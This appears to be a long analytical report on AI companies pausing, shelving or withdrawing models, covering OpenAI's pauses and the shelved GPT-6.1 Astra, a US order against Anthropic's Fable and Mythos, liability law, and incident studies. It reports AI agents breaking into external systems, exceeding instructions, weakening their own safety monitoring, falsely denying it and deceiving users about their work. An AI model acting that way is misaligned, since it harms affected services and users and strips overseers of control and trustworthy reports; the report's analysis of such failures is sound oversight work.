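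*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Each company would give up less in a joint pause than by pausing alone, since none would fall behind. A joint pause would therefore be weaker evidence about any one of them, though it might well do more for safety.

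### The promise in the Preparedness Framework

Before OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause, critics argued that it was already obliged to pause. The company's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, ranks how dangerous a model's abilities are, with Critical as the highest level. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards strict enough for that level.

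Nolan (2026) reported on 25 July, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the prototype looked "awfully like" a Critical model. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog, agreed, based on a plain reading of the policy, but pointed out that the words "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, since the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough.

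OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the prototype's rating and said only that it was reviewing the incident. Its 7 August statement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), put its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, one level below Critical, but did not mention the prototype's rating. On 1 September the company called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, which implies that it had not given the prototype that label.

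If the critics were right about the prototype, OpenAI's policy required it to halt development in July, and the company was keeping a promise when it deactivated the model. By OpenAI's account, the policy did not yet require any such step, so the two-week pause went beyond what it had promised. Nobody outside the company could determine which account was correct, because only OpenAI and its reviewers could test the model.

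OpenAI was more clearly complying with its own policy when it delayed Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the breach. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. The next day it said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by" its policy, in the words of Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

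It was also a fairly easy way to comply. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, and let the rest continue. The policy's wording arguably allowed this, because it required a halt only until OpenAI had specified suitable standards. OpenAI could end that obligation by writing the standards itself, so the policy constrained it only loosely.

Still, OpenAI could have avoided the problem by rating Astra High instead of Critical, and outsiders would have struggled to prove that rating wrong. Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause only six months earlier, so a company could clearly break such a promise. That makes the rating better evidence of care than the pause that followed. However, by announcing a Critical rating, OpenAI also told customers and future shareholders that it had an exceptionally capable model, so the announcement had some benefit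 for the company.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first announcing that it might be Critical. The length of the delay is unknown because the company had not published a release date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, confirmed the Critical rating. It also disclosed that the company had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some small experimental runs.

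OpenAI resumed releases gradually. A limited set of organisations got Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI went beyond adding a filter and trained Astra to respect security restrictions and stay within its authority. It then tested Astra with tasks based on the Hugging Face breach, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of these tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. In other tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cybersecurity requests that users had disguised to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests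 and, as with GPT-5's sycophancy scores, the company had trained the model to avoid the failures it was testing for.

OpenAI also relied on monitors that read Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) and stop suspicious activity. Forlini noted that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals. TMTPost's *美国参议员致信OpenAI* reports that Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, wrote to Altman on 10 September that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. If he was right, the monitors were a weaker safeguard for Astra, OpenAI's most dangerous model, than they would have been for its predecessors.

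Van Hollen asked what risk standard OpenAI had used to approve the release, whether any government agency had evaluated the model, and whether there had been more incidents since the Hugging Face breach. He wanted answers by 17 September, and said that OpenAI should stop offering its models immediately if it could not show that people could monitor them safely. The day before Van Hollen asked these questions, another senator, Blumenthal (2026), wrote that OpenAI's agents had tried to evade its safeguards on a larger scale than the company first disclosed. Blumenthal also cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of these failures. If those reports are accurate, outside reviewers' involvement in July is less reassuring than it seemed.

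### A second pause and a late announcement

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on American government websites over the summer. Hours later it announced that it had paused training of its latest models (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. The immediate cause seems to have been a different incident in September, when a research model gained limited internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

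This incident reflects poorly on the first pause. In August OpenAI said its new requirements would include stronger isolation from the internet, and on 28 August it restarted its largest run. About three weeks later, a model got onto the internet. OpenAI was still moving research work to the new controls in August, so this model may have been running outside them. If so, the controls did not fail, but OpenAI had resumed large-scale training before it finished putting them in place.

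After the second pause, OpenAI barred internet access when training its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. If the ban works, it addresses the fault more directly than monitoring does. OpenAI again decided for itself that it was ready to resume training.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training. It had done so on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. For the 22 days before the announcement, the public had reason to think that training was still paused. OpenAI may have wanted to see whether the new controls worked before describing them. But because it announced the start of the pause within days and the end three weeks late, it got credit for a longer pause than it took.

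No government appears to have ordered either halt. President Trump had said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI was not obeying the White House. But it was under pressure from senators of both parties, and even a careless company would have feared another incident after the Hugging Face breach.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (2026). The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October.

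In OpenAI's tests, the model did more than people asked without checking with them and showed what the company considered high levels of deception. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority or for how it told users about its work, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). A user might ask such an agent to tidy a folder, then later find that it had deleted files elsewhere without accurately reporting what it had done.

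Jain described the decision as a trade-off. A model that stops at every obstacle is safe but lazy, while one that persists finishes more tasks but is more likely to overstep. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported that it was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date less than a month earlier, so the improvement in alignment did not carry over reliably from one version to the next.

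OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only after a newspaper reported the decision. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company that shelves a model for show will normally announce it. The model had also not yet caused any public embarrassment. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o despite its own testers' doubts, and afterwards it promised to block launches over bad model behaviour. The decision to shelve Astra suggests that it was keeping that promise.

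The timing makes this less convincing. OpenAI confirmed the decision a day before its annual developer conference and a meeting of AI executives at the White House, while Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. Someone at the company may have wanted the story out. A deceptive agent would also have been a poor product, and its mistakes would have reached customers while senators were asking about the previous ones, so even a careless company looking only a few months ahead could have made the same decision.

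OpenAI also lost little by waiting. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, so OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell while it withheld the update. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second among the models it had compared. OpenAI therefore went without the update for two months at most and remained near the top. Beaumont described the decision as a delay, while most other reporters called it a cancellation. "Delay" is more accurate if GPT-6.2 Astra was essentially the withheld update with more training.

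The fault may have been easy to correct once OpenAI found it, so a quick successor does not prove that the company cut corners. Outsiders would need results for both models on the same tests to judge that. OpenAI published none when it announced the decision, and outsiders cannot run the tests themselves because they never had access to the shelved model. Any decision not to release a model has this weakness as a signal, because keeping the model private also withholds the evidence for the company's explanation.

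A shortage of computing power may also explain why OpenAI shelved the model. On 11 September Siddiqui reported that demand for Astra had left the company so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. The shortage gave OpenAI less to gain from releasing another model that needed a lot of computing power. There is no evidence that this decided the matter, and a company hiding a chip shortage would probably choose a less embarrassing explanation than deception. But OpenAI could have removed the doubt by letting METR or another outside group test GPT-6.1 Astra and publish the results.

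The decision did not meet Van Hollen's demand, which concerned GPT-6 Astra, a model the company continued to sell.

### The incidents that came out later

In June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most from May or June.

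OpenAI may not have known about the Medicare breach in June. Before the Hugging Face incident, it closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest, so it could have discovered older cases while searching its records over the summer. If so, the delay was mainly a monitoring failure. If staff knew earlier and said nothing, they concealed the breach, which would reflect much worse on the company. Either way, the Australian government lost at least two months in which it could have checked the portal for damage.

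The late disclosures also make the first pause weaker evidence that OpenAI was being careful. In August the public knew mainly about one serious breach, and stopping some training for two weeks looked like a strong reaction. By October the same pause looked like a response to a long series of failures, many of which a company could expect to become public. A careless company would have been more likely to pause over such a series than over a single breach.

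Take the accountant's invented figures again, a 0.3 chance that the company is careful and a 90% chance that a careful company acts. If careless companies would pause 40% of the time after a single breach, an observer's new probability would be

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.27 / 0.55 ≈ 0.49.

If the observer then learned of the other incidents and decided that careless companies facing all of them would pause 80% of the time, the result would fall to about 0.33, as it did for the accountant. The credit from August would shrink even though the pause itself had not changed.

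Publishing the cases hurt OpenAI, and a company that wanted to hide them would not have set up a system for tracking and disclosing them, as OpenAI did in September. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed on 20 October that agents in two recent cases had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of them had then falsely denied it. Monitoring was among the main safeguards that OpenAI had strengthened during the first pause. OpenAI could have concealed these cases more easily than the Hugging Face breach, so disclosing them is better evidence of candour than the July announcement was.

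### What Hugging Face and the others received

OpenAI investigated the breach with Hugging Face, contributed to Hugging Face's public account of it, and admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to OpenAI's most capable cybersecurity tools. These tools may help prevent another intrusion, but they are OpenAI's own products and cost it much less than they might be worth to Hugging Face. They also don't compensate Hugging Face for the staff time it spent containing the attack.

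Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and thanked the company for its collaboration. According to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he also asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others in the industry to study, and to provide $100 million worth of computing to help build defences. OpenAI's technical report partly met his request for details. There is no public record that OpenAI provided the computing or paid Hugging Face compensation.

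During the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of those services, but it did not publicly name the services or say whether it had contacted the affected account holders. Those people may have had to rely on the services to warn them.

OpenAI also warned the American agencies whose websites its agents had misused, but only after the summer was over. The Securities and Exchange Commission said the agents had accessed no nonpublic information, and the Department of Education found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases, so a prompt warning might have been most of what the agencies needed.

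OpenAI's agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, according to Kobie. Pausing training could not retrieve the images, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced compensation for those users.

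## Withdrawals under government order and the legal weight of voluntary ones

OpenAI decided when to pause and resume, but Anthropic had much less choice about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It disabled both models worldwide on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them, following an order from the US Commerce Department. The order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

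Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with strong protections against misuse for hacking. It gave Mythos, which has fewer protections, to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws.

### The order and the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government then called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended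 Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, whether abroad or in the United States, and this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not tell the company to switch the models off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

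In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could produce the same results. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

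Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

### The terms of return

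On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and an older model answers those instead. Anthropic said the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Few of the other products discussed so far returned after an outside check. But if the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see what the government gained from 18 days without the models.

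Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. In the letter that lifted the controls, the government reserves the right to reimpose them if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and offers no hearing or appeal. Such promises tie a company's hands in Quek's sense, since breaking them would be expensive. They are still poor evidence about Anthropic because it made them while its best models were offline.

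No attack is known to have resulted from the weakness, so the episode mainly harmed customers who lost a service they had built on. One of them, Legion LegalTech, had employees in Canada and sued the government on 23 June. It dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, notes that the suspension was too long for the credits that usually cover brief outages and perhaps too short to let customers end their contracts. Anthropic apologised for the disruption.

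Anthropic published no estimate of its losses. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated at the time that the ban had cut the chance of Anthropic pricing its share offering by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It reasoned that Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its main product at short notice.

### Whose intentions an order reveals

The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so practically any company would have obeyed it. If careful and careless companies both comply 100% of the time, an observer who starts with a 0.3 chance that Anthropic is careful ends with

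(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3.

The size of the loss makes no difference, because Anthropic did not choose to bear it.

Earlier that day, Anthropic had chosen to keep Fable online despite the officials' requests. A careful company would have paused the model if the weakness was as serious as Sacks said, but a pause would have protected nobody if weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the most worrying result, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. This evidence favours Anthropic's view, though the company was also preparing to sell shares and had a strong financial reason to keep its new model on the market.

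The order does not by itself show that Anthropic was careless, because the government may have had other reasons for targeting it. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon for months over military uses of its models. The National Security Agency had also pushed for emergency export controls before Fable was released, partly because of a dispute over which foreign companies had Mythos, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. An official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because none was as capable as Mythos. On that account, the government was reacting to what the model could do, and a very careful company with an equally capable model might have received the same letter.

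The order is more informative about the government, since it showed that officials would use an old power in a new way, against one company, and reverse themselves within three weeks. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but called the letter "standardless". Others doubted the authority itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the technology itself. No court settled the question, because Legion dropped its suit.

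Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT was easier to understand and comply with. On 30 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI could roughly tell which users were in Italy, so it blocked them and left the service running elsewhere. In April the authority published its conditions, and ChatGPT returned on the 28th with a clearer privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

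Neither OpenAI's compliance nor Anthropic's revealed much about the company's intentions. But OpenAI's conditions were published, so anyone could compare them with what it did. Some of the changes also helped people who had never used ChatGPT, because someone like the accountant could ask the company to erase false information about her. The American order gave outsiders nothing comparable.

### Withdrawal under the EU AI Act

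The EU AI Act has two main provisions on withdrawal by providers, the companies that develop AI systems or models. Article 20 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. A provider that has reason to believe such a system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 20*.

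That duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts or medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that stand-alone systems on the market by 2 December 2027 will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system anyway.

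Once Article 20 applies, withdrawing a faulty high-risk system will be a legal duty, so it will be weaker evidence of a company's character. Some withdrawals will have little to do with danger, since national authorities will be able to remove a high-risk system whose provider persistently fails to register it or to supply the right documents, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 83*.

Article 93 matters more for the companies discussed here because it covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). The request is in effect binding, because a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

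Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the provider of a model with systemic risk, meaning one of the most capable models, offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. An offer made early in such talks, before the Commission has threatened anything, could be a fairly good signal that the company intends to keep its promise, because it would be giving up the option of quietly dropping it. OpenAI kept that option when it set its own conditions for ending its pauses. The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 against any model.

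### American law on later repairs

Most withdrawals are voluntary, and a company considering one will ask its lawyers whether an injured person could use it as evidence in court. In American federal courts, this question falls mainly under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. If a defendant takes a measure after an injury that would have made the injury less likely had it been taken earlier, a plaintiff cannot use that measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning.

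The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it. The first is that a repair is not really an admission, because people also make repairs after accidents that were nobody's fault. This is similar to the accountant's problem with withdrawals. The second reason, which the committee found more persuasive, is that the law should not discourage people from making things safer.

The rule has large gaps. A court may admit the evidence for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury, so a withdrawal that is inadmissible in an earlier victim's case can be admissible in a later victim's. Nor does it necessarily cover the investigation behind a repair. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of a company's analysis after an accident.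 By that reasoning, a court could exclude a rollback like OpenAI's in April 2025 and still let the jury read the company's explanation of what went wrong. This makes publishing a frank explanation riskier, and therefore somewhat better evidence of care.

Another federal appeals court held in *O'Dell v. Hercules* (1990) that the rule does not protect measures a government authority has required, because excluding evidence of them would do little to encourage repairs. Oddly, a jury may therefore hear about a forced withdrawal more easily than about a voluntary one, even though a forced withdrawal provides almost no evidence about the company.

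California has a different rule, which applies to the suits against OpenAI in its state courts. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a driver blamed an accident on an aluminium gearbox, which the manufacturer later replaced with an iron one. The California Supreme Court allowed evidence of the change, holding that the state's ban on such evidence covers negligence but not strict liability, under which a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Plaintiffs who bring strict liability claims over GPT-4o may therefore be able to tell a jury about the rollback or the model's retirement, although a judge could still exclude that evidence as unfairly prejudicial.

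### The new European directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes a different approach. It expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider all the circumstances, including any recall or "other relevant intervention relating to product safety" by an authority or the company.

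The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, state that interventions such as recalls do not in themselves create a presumption that the product was defective. Under Article 7, a product is not defective merely because a better one, or an update, comes out later. A company may therefore prefer to describe its repair as an upgrade. OpenAI's announcement that it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models had caught up would be easier to defend under this article than an announcement that it was withdrawing a dangerous product.

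### A chatbot withdrawn a week after an injury

Suppose a company releases a chatbot in January 2027. In March a man asks it whether he can take two medicines together, follows its advice and ends up in hospital. A week later the company takes the chatbot offline, and he sues.

In an American federal court, Rule 407 would bar his lawyer from using the withdrawal to prove that the chatbot was defective or the company negligent. The lawyer could still demand the company's internal records about the withdrawal, because the rule limits only what a jury hears. If the company argued at trial that it had no practical way to block questions about medicines, the lawyer could answer that it had switched off the whole product within a week, so a well-advised company would not make that argument. If a second man followed the same advice after the chatbot came back, Rule 407 would not stop him from using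 the March withdrawal to show that the company knew of the danger.

In an EU country, the first man could present the withdrawal as part of his evidence that the chatbot was not as safe as people were entitled to expect. The company might reply that it had acted to calm the public and not for safety, but this would be less convincing if it had announced the withdrawal as a way to protect users. He would have to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them, but not negligence. A court could also order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refused.

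The accountant would have no claim under the directive, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, but not lost income on its own.

### Whether the law should protect withdrawals

The case for keeping withdrawals from juries is that lawyers will otherwise tell their clients to leave a dangerous product running. The case against it rests on costly signalling. If withdrawing is legally safe for everyone, careless companies will do it too. An invented example shows that both can be right. As before, suppose that looking careful is worth $10 million to a company. Without any legal consequences, withdrawing costs the careful company $4 million and the careless one $8 million. If juries can hear about the withdrawal, each company's cost also includes the extra damages it can expect to pay as a result.

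| Legal rule | Careful company's cost | Careless company's cost | Who withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juries do not hear of the withdrawal | $4 million | $8 million | Both |
| Juries hear of it, which adds $1 million for the careful company and $7 million for the careless one | $5 million | $15 million | Only the careful company |
| Juries hear of it, which adds $7 million for each | $11 million | $15 million | Neither |

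In the second row, the public learns which company is careful, but the careless company's chatbot goes on injuring people. The third row is worse on both counts. Which row is more realistic depends on whether juries can tell the companies apart. They might, because a careless company's records are more likely to show that it ignored warnings. But jurors who know about a repair may think the danger was more obvious beforehand than it really was, which would hurt careful companies too.

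On these numbers the protection seems worth having, since learning about a company's character rarely justifies leaving a harmful product in use. The court in *Ault* doubted that the protection changes what large manufacturers do. It thought a company selling tens of thousands of units would not realistically forgo an improvement, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one plaintiff from mentioning the change in court. That argument applies even more strongly to a chatbot with millions of users. If the court was right, nearly every company will withdraw a dangerous chatbot with or without the protection, so a jury that hears of a withdrawal should infer little from it.

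No published ruling appears to have applied Rule 407 to the withdrawal or rollback of a chatbot. The closest case may be Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, in which a federal judge in Florida held in May 2025 that the app could count as a product for claims about its design. The parties settled before trial. At trial, the company might have tried to exclude evidence of its later safety measures and its ban on open-ended chat for minors. No court can have applied the new directive's list to an AI product yet, because the first products it covers have not reached the market.

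## How often companies withdraw AI products and what stays behind

The companies in the earlier cases acted while reporters, users or officials were watching them closely. Most AI incidents get far less attention, and few lead anyone to withdraw a product. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) traced what followed 1,060 incidents and found that in 47 of them (4.4%), someone discontinued a product, feature or dataset permanently or for a long time.

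### What followed 1,060 incidents

Xiao and colleagues took their incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI failures and controversies that volunteers compile mainly from news reports. They used every complete entry submitted before December 2024. To draw up a list of ten kinds of response, they studied 200 incidents in which somebody had done more than issue a statement. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then searched the summary and linked articles of every incident for all ten:

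| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% |
| Lawsuit or other legal complaint | 176 | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11.4% |
| Fine, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 10.8% |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 10.6% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% |
| Change in law or policy | 79 | 7.5% |
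| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% |
| Lasting discontinuation | 47 | 4.4% |

One incident can appear in several rows. Public outcry occurred in only 9% of incidents, but Tay, Gemini's pictures, GPT-4o and Grok all provoked it. News reports may leave out many online complaints, but the famous cases still seem unrepresentative of ordinary ones.

AI companies issued statements in 489 incidents and paid compensation in 53. Some of the statements were denials. For example, when Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash involving its automated driving system, it published the vehicle's logs to suggest that the driver was at fault.

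Xiao and colleagues found a remedy in 15% of incidents, but they count penalties as well as compensation. A fine usually goes to the state, and dismissing an editor who published a fake interview doesn't compensate the person in it. The share who paid compensation, 6%, is therefore a better measure of what harmed parties received. That share could still rise, because few of the lawsuits had ended when the study was done. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, one of the 1,060 incidents, was only weeks old then, and the parties have since settled.

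### Temporary and partial withdrawals

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o and X's limits on Grok would probably not count as lasting discontinuations. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader category, "corrective and restrictive actions", which includes disabling a feature, taking a model offline, pausing a launch and limiting where or how people may use a system.

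They combined 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They used one news article to represent each entry. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini listed the responses each article described and found none in 2,803 articles. It then labelled almost all the remaining entries with up to five of 32 kinds of response.

Corrective and restrictive actions appeared in 19.5% to 25.2% of the sorted entries, depending on the database. These figures include both restrictions on systems and features and limits on their use, so the share for restrictions on systems and features alone can be no higher.

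The two studies' estimates are closer than they look. The range of 19.5% to 25.2% excludes entries in which the model found no response, and including them lowers the share to between 14% and 18%. Xiao and colleagues found 47 discontinuations, and adding the removals and recalls they found brings the total to at most 168 incidents, or 15.8%. So roughly one reported incident in six may lead someone to take something down or limit it, and fewer than one in twenty may lead to a lasting discontinuation.

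This agreement is only approximate, because Xiao and colleagues count the removal of a single piece of content, which does not necessarily restrict the system that produced it. The two studies also share many incidents, since both used the AIAAIC repository.

### What the counts miss

Both studies depend on what journalists could see, so they miss companies that quietly retrain a model after a complaint or withdraw one before any reporter notices. They could easily miss a step like OpenAI's withdrawal of a version of o4-mini in June 2025, which the company disclosed in its release notes. Lawsuits and fines are more visible, so they are probably overrepresented among the recorded responses.

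Popchanovska and colleagues could also miss later events because they used only one article for each entry, usually the first that the database linked. An article from the start of a scandal can't show whether the company withdrew the product six months later, ended a pause early, or brought a discontinued feature back under another name.

Automated coding adds errors, which matter most for rare responses. When Xiao and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's coding with human coding on 200 incidents, the model was right about the type of response 87% of the time. That check doesn't show how many of the 47 discontinuations are real. Suppose there were actually 40 discontinuations, and the model correctly identified 36 but also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 1,020 incidents. It would report 46, nearly the published figure, and 10 of them would be false.

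Popchanovska and colleagues had two people label 300 entries without seeing the model's answers. They measured agreement by dividing the number of labels both people chose by the number either chose, which gave 0.66. The model agreed with each person somewhat more, at 0.76 and 0.81. Both the people and the model were given only the names of the 32 kinds of response, without definitions, so the scores measure how similarly they interpreted the names, not whether they applied the definitions correctly.

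Two of the cases that Popchanovska and colleagues examined show labelling errors. In one, ChatGPT had falsely told a Norwegian man that he had killed two of his sons. The entry received a label for a corrective or restrictive action, but the action in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news summary tool. In the other, the technology news site CNET had published AI-written articles containing errors. Its parent company temporarily stopped publishing such articles, but neither of the two entries about CNET received the label.

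Neither study checked whether a company had done what it announced, or whether the step had worked. X's promise in January 2026 that Grok would stop undressing real people could count the same as Google's six-month pause on images of people, although testers kept getting past Grok's restrictions. A company can also be recorded as having fixed a product when it hasn't compensated the person harmed. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline said it would update the chatbot but refused him the refund, and a tribunal later ordered it to pay him about C$812.

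### What a low rate tells an observer

The accountant in the opening example supposed that 90% of careful companies and 80% of careless ones would withdraw a product. If 30% of companies are careful, 83% of incidents would then end in a withdrawal. Her figures might fit a scandal as large as Tay's, but they can't describe ordinary incidents if the overall withdrawal rate is anywhere near 4.4%.

To match that rate, suppose that careful companies discontinue a product after 10% of incidents and careless ones after 2%:

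0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.044.

A discontinuation would then raise her probability that the company is careful from 0.3 to 0.03 / 0.044, or about 0.68. If the company kept the product, the probability would fall only to 0.28, because most careful companies would have kept it too. So she learns very little from a refusal to withdraw a product after an incident that hardly anyone has noticed.

These percentages are invented, and others would fit just as well. If both types discontinued products 4.4% of the time, she would learn nothing from either choice. The 4.4% is also too low for her purpose, because many of the 1,060 incidents involved no faulty product for a company to withdraw. In one, police arrested a man who had used AI tools to harass a woman with fake nude images.

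### Which systems their owners abandon

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied far fewer cases in more detail, reconstructing 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms from news articles, court documents and social media posts. The algorithms ranged from chatbots to hand-written rules for allocating home care. Their owners had abandoned 24 of them in at least one place, and the other 16 were still in use.

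Johnson and colleagues looked for algorithms that people had campaigned against, and chose cases that covered different fields and had enough documents to reconstruct what happened. The 60% therefore doesn't measure how often algorithms are abandoned in general. Their study is more useful for understanding how a withdrawal comes about.

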